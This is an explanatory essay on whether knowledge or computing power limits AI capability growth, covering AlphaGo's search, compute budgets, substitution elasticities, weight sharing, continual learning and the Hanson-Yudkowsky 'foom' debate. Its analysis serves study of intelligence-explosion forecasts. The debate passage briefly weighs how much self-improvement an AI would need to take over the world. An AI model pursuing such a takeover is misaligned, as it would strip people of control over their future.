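# Does learned knowledge or computing power limit the growth of AI capability?

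## What it means for knowledge or compute to limit AI

AI systems have grown more capable because their developers have given them more computing power and because the systems have learned more. A modern AI system is a neural network, a large mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and building and using one takes a great deal of computation on specialised chips. People who study AI progress disagree about whether learning or computing power limits it more. The disagreement matters most for forecasts in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI, because that process might run very fast or stall early depending on what it runs short of.

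### Knowledge, and thinking with it

Knowledge here means whatever a system has learned that helps it with tasks. Most of it is stored in the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. During training, a program shows the network examples, measures the error in its outputs, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error. After enough rounds, the weights capture patterns in the data that nobody wrote down as rules. Knowledge can also be stored outside the network, in text or datasets that the system uses while it works. Copying the weights copies all the knowledge in them at once, but a network with a different design cannot use them. Text is easy to transfer between systems of any design, though each system must use computation to read it.

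A system may know a lot but still reason poorly. Psychologists distinguish crystallized intelligence, which rests on what a person already knows, from fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through something new. For AI systems, crystallized intelligence can be defined fairly precisely as the performance a system reaches with very little thinking, such as when a network answers after a single pass. Fluid intelligence is then how much the system improves on that baseline when it uses all the thinking available to it.

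The contribution of learned knowledge can be measured separately from that of search in AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat a professional player at the board game Go, because its designers could switch the search off. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how they first trained a "policy network" on about 30 million positions from human games, until it predicted the expert's move 57% of the time. The network processes a board once and gives each legal move a probability. A program that plays directly from those probabilities uses only crystallized intelligence.

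The thinking came from Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly explores possible continuations before each move. On each pass, the program walks down a tree of moves, favouring those that have scored well and those that the policy network rates highly but the search has seldom tried. When it reaches a new position, it estimates who is winning by averaging the output of a second network (the "value network") with the result of a quick simulated game played to the end. It then updates the scores of all the moves that led there. When time runs out, it plays the move it has visited most.

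Silver and colleagues rated the variants on the Elo scale, on which a lead of 230 points means winning about 79% of games. The policy network alone rated 1517 and the full program on a single machine rated 2890, so the fluid part, the search, added 1,373 points. Computation doesn't account for all of that gain, because the search also needed good networks to guide it. With a much cruder move predictor and no value network, the search rated 1457, slightly below the policy network alone.

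### Three uses of compute, and how far it goes

Compute is the amount of computation available, and AI companies use it in three ways. Training compute produces a model's weights. Inference compute runs the finished model for customers or internal work. Companies use experiment compute to find out what to build, through trial runs at various sizes, tests of new methods, and models that are never released.

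AI companies spend most of their research and development compute budgets on work other than the big training runs that the public tends to picture as the main expense. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the runs that produced released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's budget in 2024, and 22.6% and 12.3% of the budgets of the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai over roughly the following year. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data, and other research. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the calculations could be smaller than their share of the spending. Companies also spend heavily on inference. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such figures, estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, against $4.1 billion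 on research and development compute.

Two people who say that compute is the bottleneck may therefore mean different things. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models AI research using "compute" to mean only the inference compute that runs automated researchers, and warns that the model leaves out shortages of the other two kinds. A company could have enough chips to run a million automated researchers but not enough to also test their ideas.

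What a given amount of compute achieves depends on the algorithms, meaning the network's design and training method. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, so halving the compute needed doubles efficiency. Using one simple measure of capability, how well a model predicts text, the paper estimates that efficiency in matching GPT-2, an early language model, rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

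A single multiplier of this sort can mislead. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest standard of text prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding standard, which takes more compute with either design. The transformer is therefore a scale-dependent improvement, meaning that its benefit grows with the compute used. A laboratory with few chips gets much less out of the same discovery.

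Knowledge here does not include algorithms, although people had to learn them. Algorithms matter to the question because they change how much compute or data an AI system needs to learn a given thing.

### The intelligence explosion

The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could in turn design even better ones. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

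"Unquestionably" is too strong. Cunningham and colleagues give two reasons why a machine that can improve itself might still not explode. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, so that progress slows even as the researchers get better. Or the process may run into a shortage of something that cleverness does not supply. What Good needed, and did not show, is that each round of improvement makes the next one come faster. In this sense an intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration in AI capability caused by AI improving AI. (Cunningham and colleagues keep the phrase for something more extreme, capability that would reach infinity in a finite time.)

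Good's argument also leaves open which part of the technology the machines improve. The research group Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) separates better software, better chip designs and more chip factories. Software has the shortest delays, since training a new model takes about three months while building a factory takes years. This is why there is interest in a software intelligence explosion, which would happen without any increase in the number of chips. Tadepalli's version also holds the number of human researchers fixed. The question of whether knowledge or compute is the limit is clearest in this narrower case, because all improvement has to happen on existing hardware.

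### Binding constraints and substitution

In economics, an elasticity is the percentage change in output caused by a one percent change in one input while the others stay fixed. The binding constraint is the input whose increase would raise output most, because its shortage limits what the others can contribute.

AlphaGo reached a point where hardware was no longer its main limit. With the networks unchanged, going from one graphics chip to eight raised its rating by 709 points, but going from eight to 280, and from one machine to many, added only another 278. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained its successor, AlphaGo Zero, with a different method and a better network design. It reached a rating of 5,185 on a single machine with four chips, though these were of a newer type.

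A shortage of one input can stop progress if more of another can't make up for it. Tadepalli points out that standard models of innovation add up research effort as if it were all the same, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If that seems wrong, then quantity can't fully replace quality, and a model that assumes it can will miss a possible bottleneck.

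The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how readily one input replaces another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula in which σ is a constant, and a small example shows what it does. Suppose that output R comes from knowledge K and compute C with equal weights:

R = (0.5 K^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.5 C^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

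Both inputs start at 1, so R is 1 as well. Now let knowledge grow while compute stays put.

If σ is 0.5, the formula reduces to R = 1/(0.5/K + 0.5/C). Ten times the knowledge, with compute unchanged, gives R = 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.8. As knowledge grows without limit, the first term approaches zero and R approaches a ceiling of 1/0.5, or 2. Cunningham and colleagues use a similar expression for two necessary processes whose compute requirements add up. Even if one process needed no compute, the other would need as much as before.

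If σ is 2, the formula becomes R = (0.5√K + 0.5√C)². Multiplying knowledge by ten now raises output to about 4.3, and output keeps rising as long as knowledge does.

| Knowledge, with compute fixed at 1 | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| Without limit | approaches 2 | no ceiling | no ceiling |

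Knowledge and compute are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, in which case the scarcer one caps output. After the tenfold rise in knowledge, with σ at 0.5, one percent more knowledge adds only 0.09% to output and one percent more compute adds 0.91%, so compute is the binding constraint. With σ at 2, compute is just as scarce but no longer binds, because one percent more knowledge adds 0.76% to output and one percent more compute adds 0.24%.

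The ceiling can be high, however. The figure of 2 comes from giving the inputs equal weights. If compute has a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.5, and σ stays at 0.5, output can rise tenfold before it levels off. So showing that two inputs are complements does not alone show that an explosion would be small. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI as saying that how far a software-driven acceleration could go before compute stopped it depends on how strongly experiments and insight complement each other, and that Epoch knew of no good estimate. Whitfill and Wu have since tried to measure σ for compute and research labour, and got one estimate above 1 and one below.

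Go does not settle whether knowledge and compute are substitutes or complements either. Without lookahead, AlphaGo Zero's network had an Elo rating of 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the original AlphaGo, which searched using 176 graphics chips. Here knowledge seems to substitute for search. But the same network gained more than 2,000 points with search, which looks more like the two are complements. Elo points are not units of output in the formula's sense, so they can't be used to estimate σ.

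### Why the two are hard to pull apart

In practice, compute turns data into knowledge, so knowledge and compute are less separate than the example suggests. AlphaGo Zero is a particularly direct case. It started from random weights and the rules of the game, with no human games to learn from. It played against itself, running a search at each position that usually found stronger moves than the network alone would have chosen. Training then adjusted the network to match the search results and predict the eventual winner, and the improved network guided the next round of searching. This cycle is sometimes called a knowledge production loop. The strongest version played 29 million such games over about 40 days, and that very large amount of computation produced the knowledge the finished program uses to play.

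This makes some claims about bottlenecks ambiguous. A system may lack knowledge because nobody has had the compute to train it further, in which case more chips would fix the problem. Or the data may not exist, and chips alone would not help much. In Go, compute can produce the data, because the rules determine exactly who won and a program can generate as many games as it has time for. Algorithms make the distinction between knowledge and compute even less clear. The comparison of transformers and LSTMs by Gundlach and colleagues implies that some better methods bring their full benefit only to those with a lot of compute, so it is hard to separate the effects of better algorithms from those of more chips.

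The constraint can also change over time, so an answer for 2020 may not hold in 2027. In the earlier example, with σ at 0.5, knowledge at 10 and compute at 1, compute binds. If compute rises to 100 while knowledge stays at 10, output climbs to about 18, and adding knowledge would then help most. Cunningham and colleagues expect something similar in AI research. AI may speed up one part of the work until a part it cannot help with holds everything back, so growth would spurt and then stall. Money can also shift the constraint, because more capable systems earn revenue that buys chips and data.

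### The positions

Some argue that AI systems could set off an intelligence explosion if all copies share what each one learns. Others reply that useful knowledge is slow to gather because it comes from experience in the real world. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the think tank GovAI, says this is true even of AI research in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the news site Transformer. Another reply is that better learning algorithms will be more sample-efficient, meaning they will need less data to learn a skill. Steven Byrnes's essay *Foom & Doom 1* describes an extreme version of this view, a "brain in a box in a basement" that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months on very little compute. Still others think that computing power limits progress regardless of what anyone knows, partly because, as Epoch AI points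 out, it often takes a lot of compute to find out whether a new algorithm still works at a larger scale.

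## The case that shared learning could drive an intelligence explosion

### Identical copies

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, long thought computer models were less powerful than the brain. He changed his mind early in 2023, mainly because digital networks can share what they learn.

Hinton, in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, traces the digital advantage in sharing knowledge to hardware. A digital network's weights are numbers that work the same way on any computer able to run the program. Analog computers and brains learn connection strengths that suit the quirks of one piece of hardware. Nobody can copy those into another brain, so the knowledge is lost when its owner dies. A younger learner can only imitate the older one's outputs. AI developers call this method distillation when they train one model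 on the outputs of another. Hinton calls education of this kind slow and painful. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports an example Hinton gave at a 2023 conference, in which someone who has learned a lot of quantum mechanics faces a long job getting anyone else to understand it.

Copies of a digital network can also combine what they have learned by averaging their weights or weight changes, which is called weight sharing. Hinton described the process on a 2026 podcast quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*. Each copy runs on its own hardware, sees its own data, and calculates from that data how each of its weights should change. The copies then exchange these proposed changes, and every copy applies the average. For example, if a weight is 0.50 in three copies and the proposed changes are +0.03, −0.01 and +0.04, the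 average is +0.02, so the weight becomes 0.52 in all three. Because the copies are still identical afterwards, they can repeat the process indefinitely.

This method loses nothing over a single small step. Training moves each weight according to the slope of the error, and the slope of an average is the average of the slopes. So if a thousand copies each process one equal batch of data and average their changes, they end up with exactly the weights one copy would have after a single step on all thousand batches. This is no longer guaranteed if the copies train separately for weeks before averaging, because their weights will have diverged.

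Hinton estimated the advantage in an interview with the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. Copies of a model with a trillion weights exchange on the order of a trillion bits each time they share, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. A sentence carries perhaps 100 bits, and people in conversation exchange a few bits a second, or ten at best. One round of sharing therefore moves about as many bits as 10 billion sentences, which would take a person about 3,200 years of nonstop talking at ten bits a second.

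Hinton told Mitchell that digital systems are billions of times better than people at sharing. The abstract of the University of Bristol's Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture, which Hinton gave in June 2025, has "millions" instead. Both figures can be right because the rate depends on how often the copies share. Sharing a trillion bits every 100 seconds is a billion times faster than ten bits a second, but sharing that many once a day is only a little over a million times faster.

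Both figures measure traffic, though, and traffic is not the same as new knowledge. Suppose that one copy reads a single 100-bit sentence. The resulting change can touch all trillion weights, so it may take a trillion bits to send. But every other copy already has the old weights and the same training procedure. If it received the sentence instead, it could calculate the identical change for itself. The trillion bits contain at most 100 bits of news. In the notation of information theory, if a fixed procedure calculates the weight change ΔW from the shared weights W and the data D, then

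H(ΔW | W) ≤ H(D)

where H is the average number of bits it takes to describe something, and the bar means that the recipient already knows what follows it. A copy that has read 50,000 such sentences can pass on at most five million bits of news, however many weights it has.

When a thousand copies of a model share weights, each reads a thousandth of the text and benefits from all of it. For text that any copy could have read, weight sharing therefore divides training compute among many chips, and Hinton's multiples don't measure how much more the copies will know at the end.

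A stronger part of Hinton's comparison still holds after the correction. A surgeon with twenty years of practice has learned far more than she can put into words, and most of that knowledge is lost when she retires. A weight change can transfer skills that nobody could write down. The argument is also stronger for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps on their own. A neural network can process images thousands of times faster than a brain could, so running one copy faster can partly replace running many copies. But an agent that deals with people has to wait for their replies. In the real world, Hinton told Mitchell, "you can't get experience faster". The number of copies then determines how much experience they collect each day, and there is no existing dataset that one fast copy could read instead.

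Averaging has a drawback that Hinton's account leaves out. If only one copy in 10,000 meets a certain problem, the average divides its proposed change by 10,000. Developers can compensate by repeating the rare example or taking larger training steps. But sharing what one copy learns is less automatic than Hinton implied at the 2023 conference, where he said that when one model learns something "all the others know it."

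### Agents that learn on the job

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) bases a forecast on agents of this kind. He argues that people get better at their work mostly by doing it. He therefore expects that once AI systems reach roughly human ability, they will improve further mainly through continual learning, which is lasting learning from experience after deployment. He thinks forecasts in which AI writes its successor's code or designs better chips have neglected this.

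Patel illustrates the point with a dinner conversation. A biologist said her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel answers that a job involves a great many such small judgements, which differ between laboratories and from day to day, and that building a separate training process for each would never be worthwhile. Human workers are valuable because they pick these things up as they go. In December 2025 Patel saw no robust and efficient way for AI systems to do the same, and thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years.

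If it does arrive, AI agents could pool what they learn through a scheme that the AI researcher Beren Millidge suggested to Patel. Agents across the economy would share a common reasoning core, and each would also have the skills for its own job. A central "hive mind" model would absorb what they all learned on the job, in batches, by distillation. A firm that took on another AI accountant would then get one that started with the experience of all the others. Patel adds that the new accountant could read a company's entire message history in minutes.

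If 10,000 copies each work for one month, together they gather about 830 years of experience. A human career lasts perhaps 40 years, so the central model would take in about twenty careers' worth of experience every month. This experience would be broad, but because each copy worked for only a month, none would have seen how a decision turned out a year later. The copies may also learn many of the same things in their first month on a job.

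Shared learning could help even an AI that needs far more data than a person. In a comment on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, a reader proposes treating all the copies of an AI as one learner. This collective might need 1,000 times as much data as a person to get good at something, but with tens of thousands of copies collecting data, it would still learn faster than a person does. At that ratio, a month's work by 10,000 copies is worth ten months of one person's experience. The commenter makes an exception for learning to win a war, because nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars.

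People differ enormously in how much they contribute to knowledge work, whereas copies of one model are about equally capable. Patel infers that comparing a model with the median worker will at first overstate the model's value, because the best people do a disproportionate share of the important work. Once a model matches the best people, every copy will too, and he thinks the effect could be explosive.

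But he expects diminishing returns from deployment. The first 1,000 AI consultants would each learn a lot and the next 1,000 less, and he doubts that the millionth would see anything very important that the other 999,999 had missed. A short calculation shows why he might be right. Suppose one copy has probability p of meeting a situation in a month of work. If the copies' experiences are independent, the chance that at least one of N copies meets it that month is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

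| How often the situation comes up | 1 copy | 1,000 copies | 10,000 copies | 1,000,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 months of work | 1% | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Once in 10,000 months | 0.01% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| Once in 1,000,000 months | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |

A thousand copies are enough to meet all the common situations within a month, and further copies help only with rare ones. Rare situations matter a lot in aviation or medicine, and perhaps less in consulting. The lessons from them are also the ones that simple averaging dilutes most.

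Patel suspects that learning from deployment will follow a power law in the number of copies, so that each tenfold increase in copies multiplies what the model learns by the same factor. If the exponent were 0.3, increasing the copies from 1,000 to a million would multiply what the model learns by only about eight.

Patel also doesn't expect the first company with continual learning to leave the others behind. He thinks a company will more likely make a partial advance that its rivals soon copy, though he grants that a sudden, complete solution would decide the race. Other advantages that people expected to reinforce themselves, such as having more chatbot users, have so far done little to reduce competition between AI companies. The intelligence explosion Patel describes would therefore happen across the industry, with billions of human-like intelligences that can merge what they learn.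 He expects this within a decade or two.

### Knowledge that a system makes for itself

AI systems can also gain new knowledge without customers. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, and the same method could in principle work for any subject in which a system can try things and observe the results.

The loop starts from stored knowledge, either in a network's weights or in data the system can consult. The system uses that knowledge and compute to think through problems, and reaches better answers than its quick judgement would have given. It then acts on those answers or tests them, and adds the results to its stored knowledge. Training on the results improves its quick judgement, so the next round of thinking starts from a better point.

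In Sana's podcast interview *Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded in 2024, Hinton described the same process in terms of intuition and reasoning. People use their intuitions to reason, but when a conclusion conflicts with an intuition, they may realise that the intuition has to change. He compared this to the way search corrects the network in AlphaGo and its successors. Each correction is new training data that no human player had to supply. Hinton credited this data for AlphaGo's "move 37", which experts at first took for a mistake and later recognised as brilliant.

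AlphaGo entered the loop with human games to learn from. AlphaZero, a later program that also learned chess and the Japanese game shogi, started with only the rules. It learned many concepts that human players use and some that they do not. These concepts exist only in its weights, so another copy of AlphaZero has them immediately, while a person would have to work them out from its play.

Language models complete only part of the loop. They start with an enormous amount of human writing, and they can reason in writing before they answer. They also generate some of their own training data. People or other models rank a model's answers, and training favours the higher-ranked ones. Developers also train a model on good examples of its own reasoning, or use those examples to train smaller models.

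The difficulty is judging whether an answer was good. In mathematics and programming, the verdict can be almost as certain as the result of a Go game, because a computer can check a formal proof or run a test. There is no such quick and certain way to check a business plan or a theory of ageing, and the range of possible approaches is far wider than in Go.

The feedback does not have to be perfect, however. Hinton recalled training a network to recognise handwritten digits from examples with half the labels wrong. Its error rate still fell to 5% or less. If the wrong labels are random, the correct digit is still by far the most common label, with 50% of the labels against under 6% for each of the other nine. But a system that grades its own work may make the same mistake every time. The wrong answer then becomes the most common one, and each round of training reinforces it.

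The loop matters for forecasts because it could transform the world without any machine that reasons much better than people do. A system with an IQ of 300, as far as such a number means anything, would have to discover bacteria before it could think of antibiotics if it knew only what people knew in the year 600. A system that reasoned about as well as a good current model could already list the treatments if it knew everything humanity would otherwise find out over the next few hundred years.

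A large number of competent AI researchers might build up a shared stock of knowledge piece by piece. Once one of them had stored a discovery, the others would not need to make it again. The stored knowledge would remain useful however clever the systems became, because working everything out from first principles each time would waste compute.

I. J. Good instead described machines that improve their own intelligence. This process and the shared-learning loop could reinforce each other, since AI research is one of the subjects the loop can work on. A system might add to its knowledge over many rounds before it found an algorithm that improved its thinking, and every round after that would produce more. Without such improvements, the loop has less explosive potential, because the system has to make each new round of discoveries with the same quality of thinking.

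### An explosion among many minds

Hinton's copies must stay identical to keep averaging their weight changes. But Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, think that powerful intelligence comes from minds that differ and interact. They say the familiar picture of a single mind improving itself to godlike intelligence is almost certainly wrong.

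Proponents argue that there have been several earlier intelligence explosions, and that in each one groups began to think together in a new way while individual brains did not improve. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups. Language let knowledge accumulate over generations without anyone having to rebuild all of it. Writing, law and bureaucracy then let institutions coordinate over longer periods than any of their members could. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the system did for the wider economy, and proponents argue that the system was in that sense more intelligent than he was. On this view, language models continue the series because they learn from the record that all this communication left behind.

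The primate example fits the argument poorly because the "social brain" hypothesis that Evans and colleagues cite links larger groups to larger brains, and a larger brain is an upgrade to the individual's hardware. The examples of language and writing fit better, and Joseph Henrich's account of cultural evolution develops that part of the case in much more detail.

They also draw on an experiment with reasoning models, language models that write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Evans, Agüera y Arcas and other researchers found something like a debate in the chains of thought of two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with distinct points of view questioning and checking one another. The researchers prompted and amplified this pattern to test whether it helped, and concluded that it accounts for the models' advantage in accuracy on hard problems. Nobody had trained the models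 to argue with themselves, and the behaviour increased even when training rewarded only correct answers.

This is good evidence that debate helps a model think through a problem, but weaker evidence that shared learning could drive an intelligence explosion, because it does not show that anything the model works out in a debate lasts after the debate ends. Separate agents might also do worse than one model arguing with itself, since they would have to coordinate.

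Evans and colleagues expect the pattern to spread to much larger groups. An agent with a difficult task can already start new copies of itself, give each a part of the work and combine the results. They imagine that a copy that gets stuck could do the same, so that societies of agents form and dissolve as needed. Eventually eight billion people would work with hundreds of billions of agents, and later trillions. Because so many agents would need organising, they want developers to put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves. Their model is the courtroom, which works because the roles of judge, attorney and jury are well defined, whoever fills them.

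Evans and colleagues' view conflicts with Hinton's on what sharing should preserve. Averaging makes the copies alike, which removes the differences that Evans and colleagues think good reasoning depends on. Millidge's specialists are a sort of compromise, since they differ while they work and pool their lessons afterwards. But agents with different weights have to share most of what they know as text. Even if machines read and write far faster than people talk, this is much closer to human speech than to Hinton's trillion-bit exchanges.

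Evans and colleagues also write that in a very real sense the intelligence explosion "is already here". That may be fair if "intelligence explosion" means a new kind of collective intelligence. But they do not estimate how fast capability is growing or whether that growth drives further growth, so they have not shown that a self-sustaining acceleration is under way.

### From faster learning to acceleration

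Shared learning could make AI systems learn faster, make AI capability improve faster, and make that improvement accelerate. These are different claims, and the second and third each require something the previous one does not. People who argue for an explosion sometimes treat them as the same claim.

Learning speeds up only if the copies have different experiences and merging them preserves what each one learned. The lessons also have to be useful elsewhere. What a copy learns about how one laboratory prepares its slides may not help at another, and Patel himself stresses that much of most jobs is specific to one company.

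Shared learning would speed up capability growth only if a shortage of knowledge is what limits it. If compute is the limit, extra knowledge adds little. Hinton says that sharing between copies is why today's chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person, so past progress already includes much of the benefit. A forecaster who adds the advantage of sharing to the past trend would be counting it twice. The lasting lessons from real-world work that Patel has in mind would be more of a real addition to that trend.

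Growth in capability accelerates only if the rate of gain keeps rising. Suppose a system without sharing gains 1 unit of capability a month, or 12 in a year, and sharing raises the monthly gain to 10. If the gain then stays at 10, the system improves ten times as fast, by 120 units a year, but at a constant rate.

| Monthly gain after sharing begins | Gain in year 1 | Gain in year 2 |
|---|---|---|
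| Stays at 10 | 120 | 120 |
| Starts at 10 and grows by 10% a month | 214 | 671 |
| Starts at 10 and shrinks by 10% a month | 72 | 20 |

Sharing provides the same tenfold jump in every row, but only the middle row shows acceleration. In the bottom row, the total never passes 100 units, however long the system keeps learning. Which row is realistic depends on whether the knowledge gained in one month speeds up the next month's learning by more than the dwindling supply of easy lessons slows it down.

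Patel's agents could drive an intelligence explosion by earning money for chips to run more copies. Growing compute would then sustain the acceleration, and each added copy would teach the central model less than the one before. With a fixed stock of chips, the agents would have to learn something that improves learning itself, such as a training method that needs fewer examples. Experience in AI research could lead directly to such an improvement, but ten thousand months of consulting probably would not.

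## Whether useful knowledge must be gathered slowly

Hinton and Patel describe how AI systems could spread knowledge once one of them has it. How fast a system can acquire that knowledge is a separate and older debate. Useful knowledge may consist mostly of small lessons that somebody has to learn from the world one at a time, in which case AI capability would grow gradually and many companies would share in the growth. But a good enough learner may be able to pick up most of what it needs quickly, which could let one project pull far ahead of the rest.

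### Content and architecture

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about whether useful knowledge must be gathered slowly in late 2008 on their shared blog. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts, with some later ones. "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for an AI improving itself so fast that within weeks or even hours nothing else comes close to its abilities.

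Hanson divided a mind into its architecture, the most important and least modular features, and its content, the many small modular ones. Content is mostly what a system has learned, though he also included the built-in expectations that guide which patterns a baby attends to. He thought that "AI just won't happen without a whole lot of content". He pictured a large community of developers who have real customers, follow common standards and share content. Such an industry might grow very quickly as a whole, but it is hard to see how one project in it would get far ahead of the others.

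Hanson based this on a view of innovation from economics, in which most of the value comes from many small improvements. He thought minds were like cities. Cities work well when people get many details right, so nobody expects a genius to discover the theory of cities and build a new city that empties all the old ones.

Hanson also calculated that twenty deep insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would multiply it by about a million, or six powers of ten. He thought an AI would need at least twenty powers of ten to take over the world. Yudkowsky answered that he had in mind two to six, counted from the point where an AI could keep improving itself to the point where it could build nanotechnology. If the two men were measuring the same thing, which isn't clear, Hanson's twenty insights would have been enough on Yudkowsky's numbers.

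Yudkowsky held that intelligence is a matter of "being able to learn lots of things" rather than already knowing them. He thought a well-designed mind would learn more than a person does from less data and with less computation. It would still need some data, but it could learn enough from a small group of programmers and later from whatever it found online. An intelligence explosion could take two years rather than a week and still support the same conclusion, so long as it happened in one place.

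He also doubted that AI systems could trade content as Hanson imagined. If two systems see an apple for the first time and each forms its own concept of it, what they later learn about apples is in effect written in two different languages. Different architectures make the problem worse. In 2008 a developer usually found it easier to give a new program some standard examples and let it learn from scratch. Improvements would therefore tend to stay in the system that made them. Hanson replied that new technologies usually begin with a confusing variety of designs and then settle on a standard, and that commercial developers work much harder at compatibility than visionaries do.

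### The example of Cyc

Hanson's main example was Cyc, a project that the AI researcher Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to give a computer common sense. Lenat's staff entered everyday facts and rules by hand in a logical language, and a program drew conclusions from them. General rules greatly reduced the number of facts they had to enter. For example, from the rule that two biological groups have no members in common unless one contains the other, the program can conclude that no mouse is a moose, along with countless similar facts. The entries were still hard to get right. Lenat (1995) pointed out that everyday assertions are true only by default, and that some of his own examples are wrong during heart surgery. The staff therefore also had to work out the contexts in which each entry holds.

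Lenat had earlier written EURISKO, a self-improving program that Yudkowsky admired. Lenat concluded from it that architecture is overrated, and that AI systems learn slowly because they know so little. He expected Cyc to eventually know enough to read and learn for itself. In 1995 he thought this point was near and had very high hopes for the next ten years. Sixteen years later Hanson conceded that Cyc still did not learn fast. He suggested that it might need more content, or that Lenat might have chosen the wrong content or format.

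Yudkowsky thought that hardly anything in Cyc was knowledge. He proposed replacing every English name in a program with a meaningless code and seeing what the program could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play exactly as before. A Cyc entry about Paris being the capital of France would become a link between three codes, and nothing would connect any of them to a city. Hanson answered that a person couldn't hold a conversation either if every word they spoke or heard turned into a random code.

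Hanson is right that the test is less decisive than it looks. A language model also handles words as arbitrary numbers, and it works because it has learned how people use those words from an enormous amount of text. Lenat's missed forecast is better evidence against Cyc, but it counts against entering common sense by hand much more than against Hanson's broader claim that a mind needs a lot of content.

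Language models contain a lot of knowledge, as Hanson expected. But they acquired it when developers trained a general architecture on raw text, and Hanson had called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from this approach. Yudkowsky expected a system that could learn from little data, but these models train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. People still disagree about whose view was closer to correct.

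### Experiments that take time

Text contains knowledge that people have already gathered. Once a system has read all of it, the system has to find out new things, and Luuk (2026) argues in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that this takes time however intelligent the system is. Luuk works at the drug company Pfizer, and drug development has clear examples of such delays. Chemists need days or weeks to make a candidate drug, toxicity tests take weeks or months, and clinical trials take years. A brilliant chemist may choose better candidates, but the trials still take just as long.

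Even brilliant thinkers of the past were held back by missing results. Archimedes was perhaps as clever as Einstein, but he could not have arrived at relativity without algebraic notation, centuries of planetary observations, and the 1880s experiments on the speed of light.

One might object that a superintelligence could reason its way to new knowledge from existing data. Luuk replies that such reasoning becomes knowledge only after an experiment confirms it, and gives the example of the Higgs boson, which theorists predicted in 1964 and experimenters detected in 2012. But physicists built on that prediction for decades before anyone confirmed it, and a machine could do the same if its predictions were good enough.

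Luuk puts the argument into a small model. Two agents know the same things, and each has to choose which of many hypotheses to test next. A share r of the hypotheses are productive, meaning that a test would confirm them and the agent would gain something. An agent's skill b is the probability that it picks out the best productive hypothesis. The rest of the time it chooses blindly and succeeds with probability r. Its chance of success on each test is therefore b + (1 − b)r. If every test takes equally long, an agent with skill b1 progresses faster than one with skill b2 by the factor

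M = (b1 + (1 − b1)r) / (b2 + (1 − b2)r)

With b1 = 0.9 and b2 = 0.1, M is only 1.7 if half the hypotheses are productive, because blind guessing then works nearly as well as skill. M rises to 0.91/0.19, or 4.8, if one in ten is productive, and to 8.3 if one in a hundred is. As productive hypotheses become rarer still, M approaches its upper limit of b1/b2, which is 9.

Luuk then simulated the search with 100 real hypotheses and up to nine dead ends for each. The hypotheses had a tree of prerequisites, so an agent could test some only after confirming others. A "regular" researcher had a skill of 0.1 and a superintelligence had 0.9. A test took 1 unit of time in digital fields and 100 in physical ones. Some versions added ten points at which the agent had to wait for approval. The times below are how long an agent took to make every gain it could, averaged over 100 runs.

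| Scenario | Regular researcher | Superintelligence | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% known at the start, no added dead ends | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| 70% known, three dead ends per real hypothesis | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Digital, 10% known, nine dead ends per real hypothesis | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| The same, with approval delays | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical, 10% known, nine dead ends per real hypothesis | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
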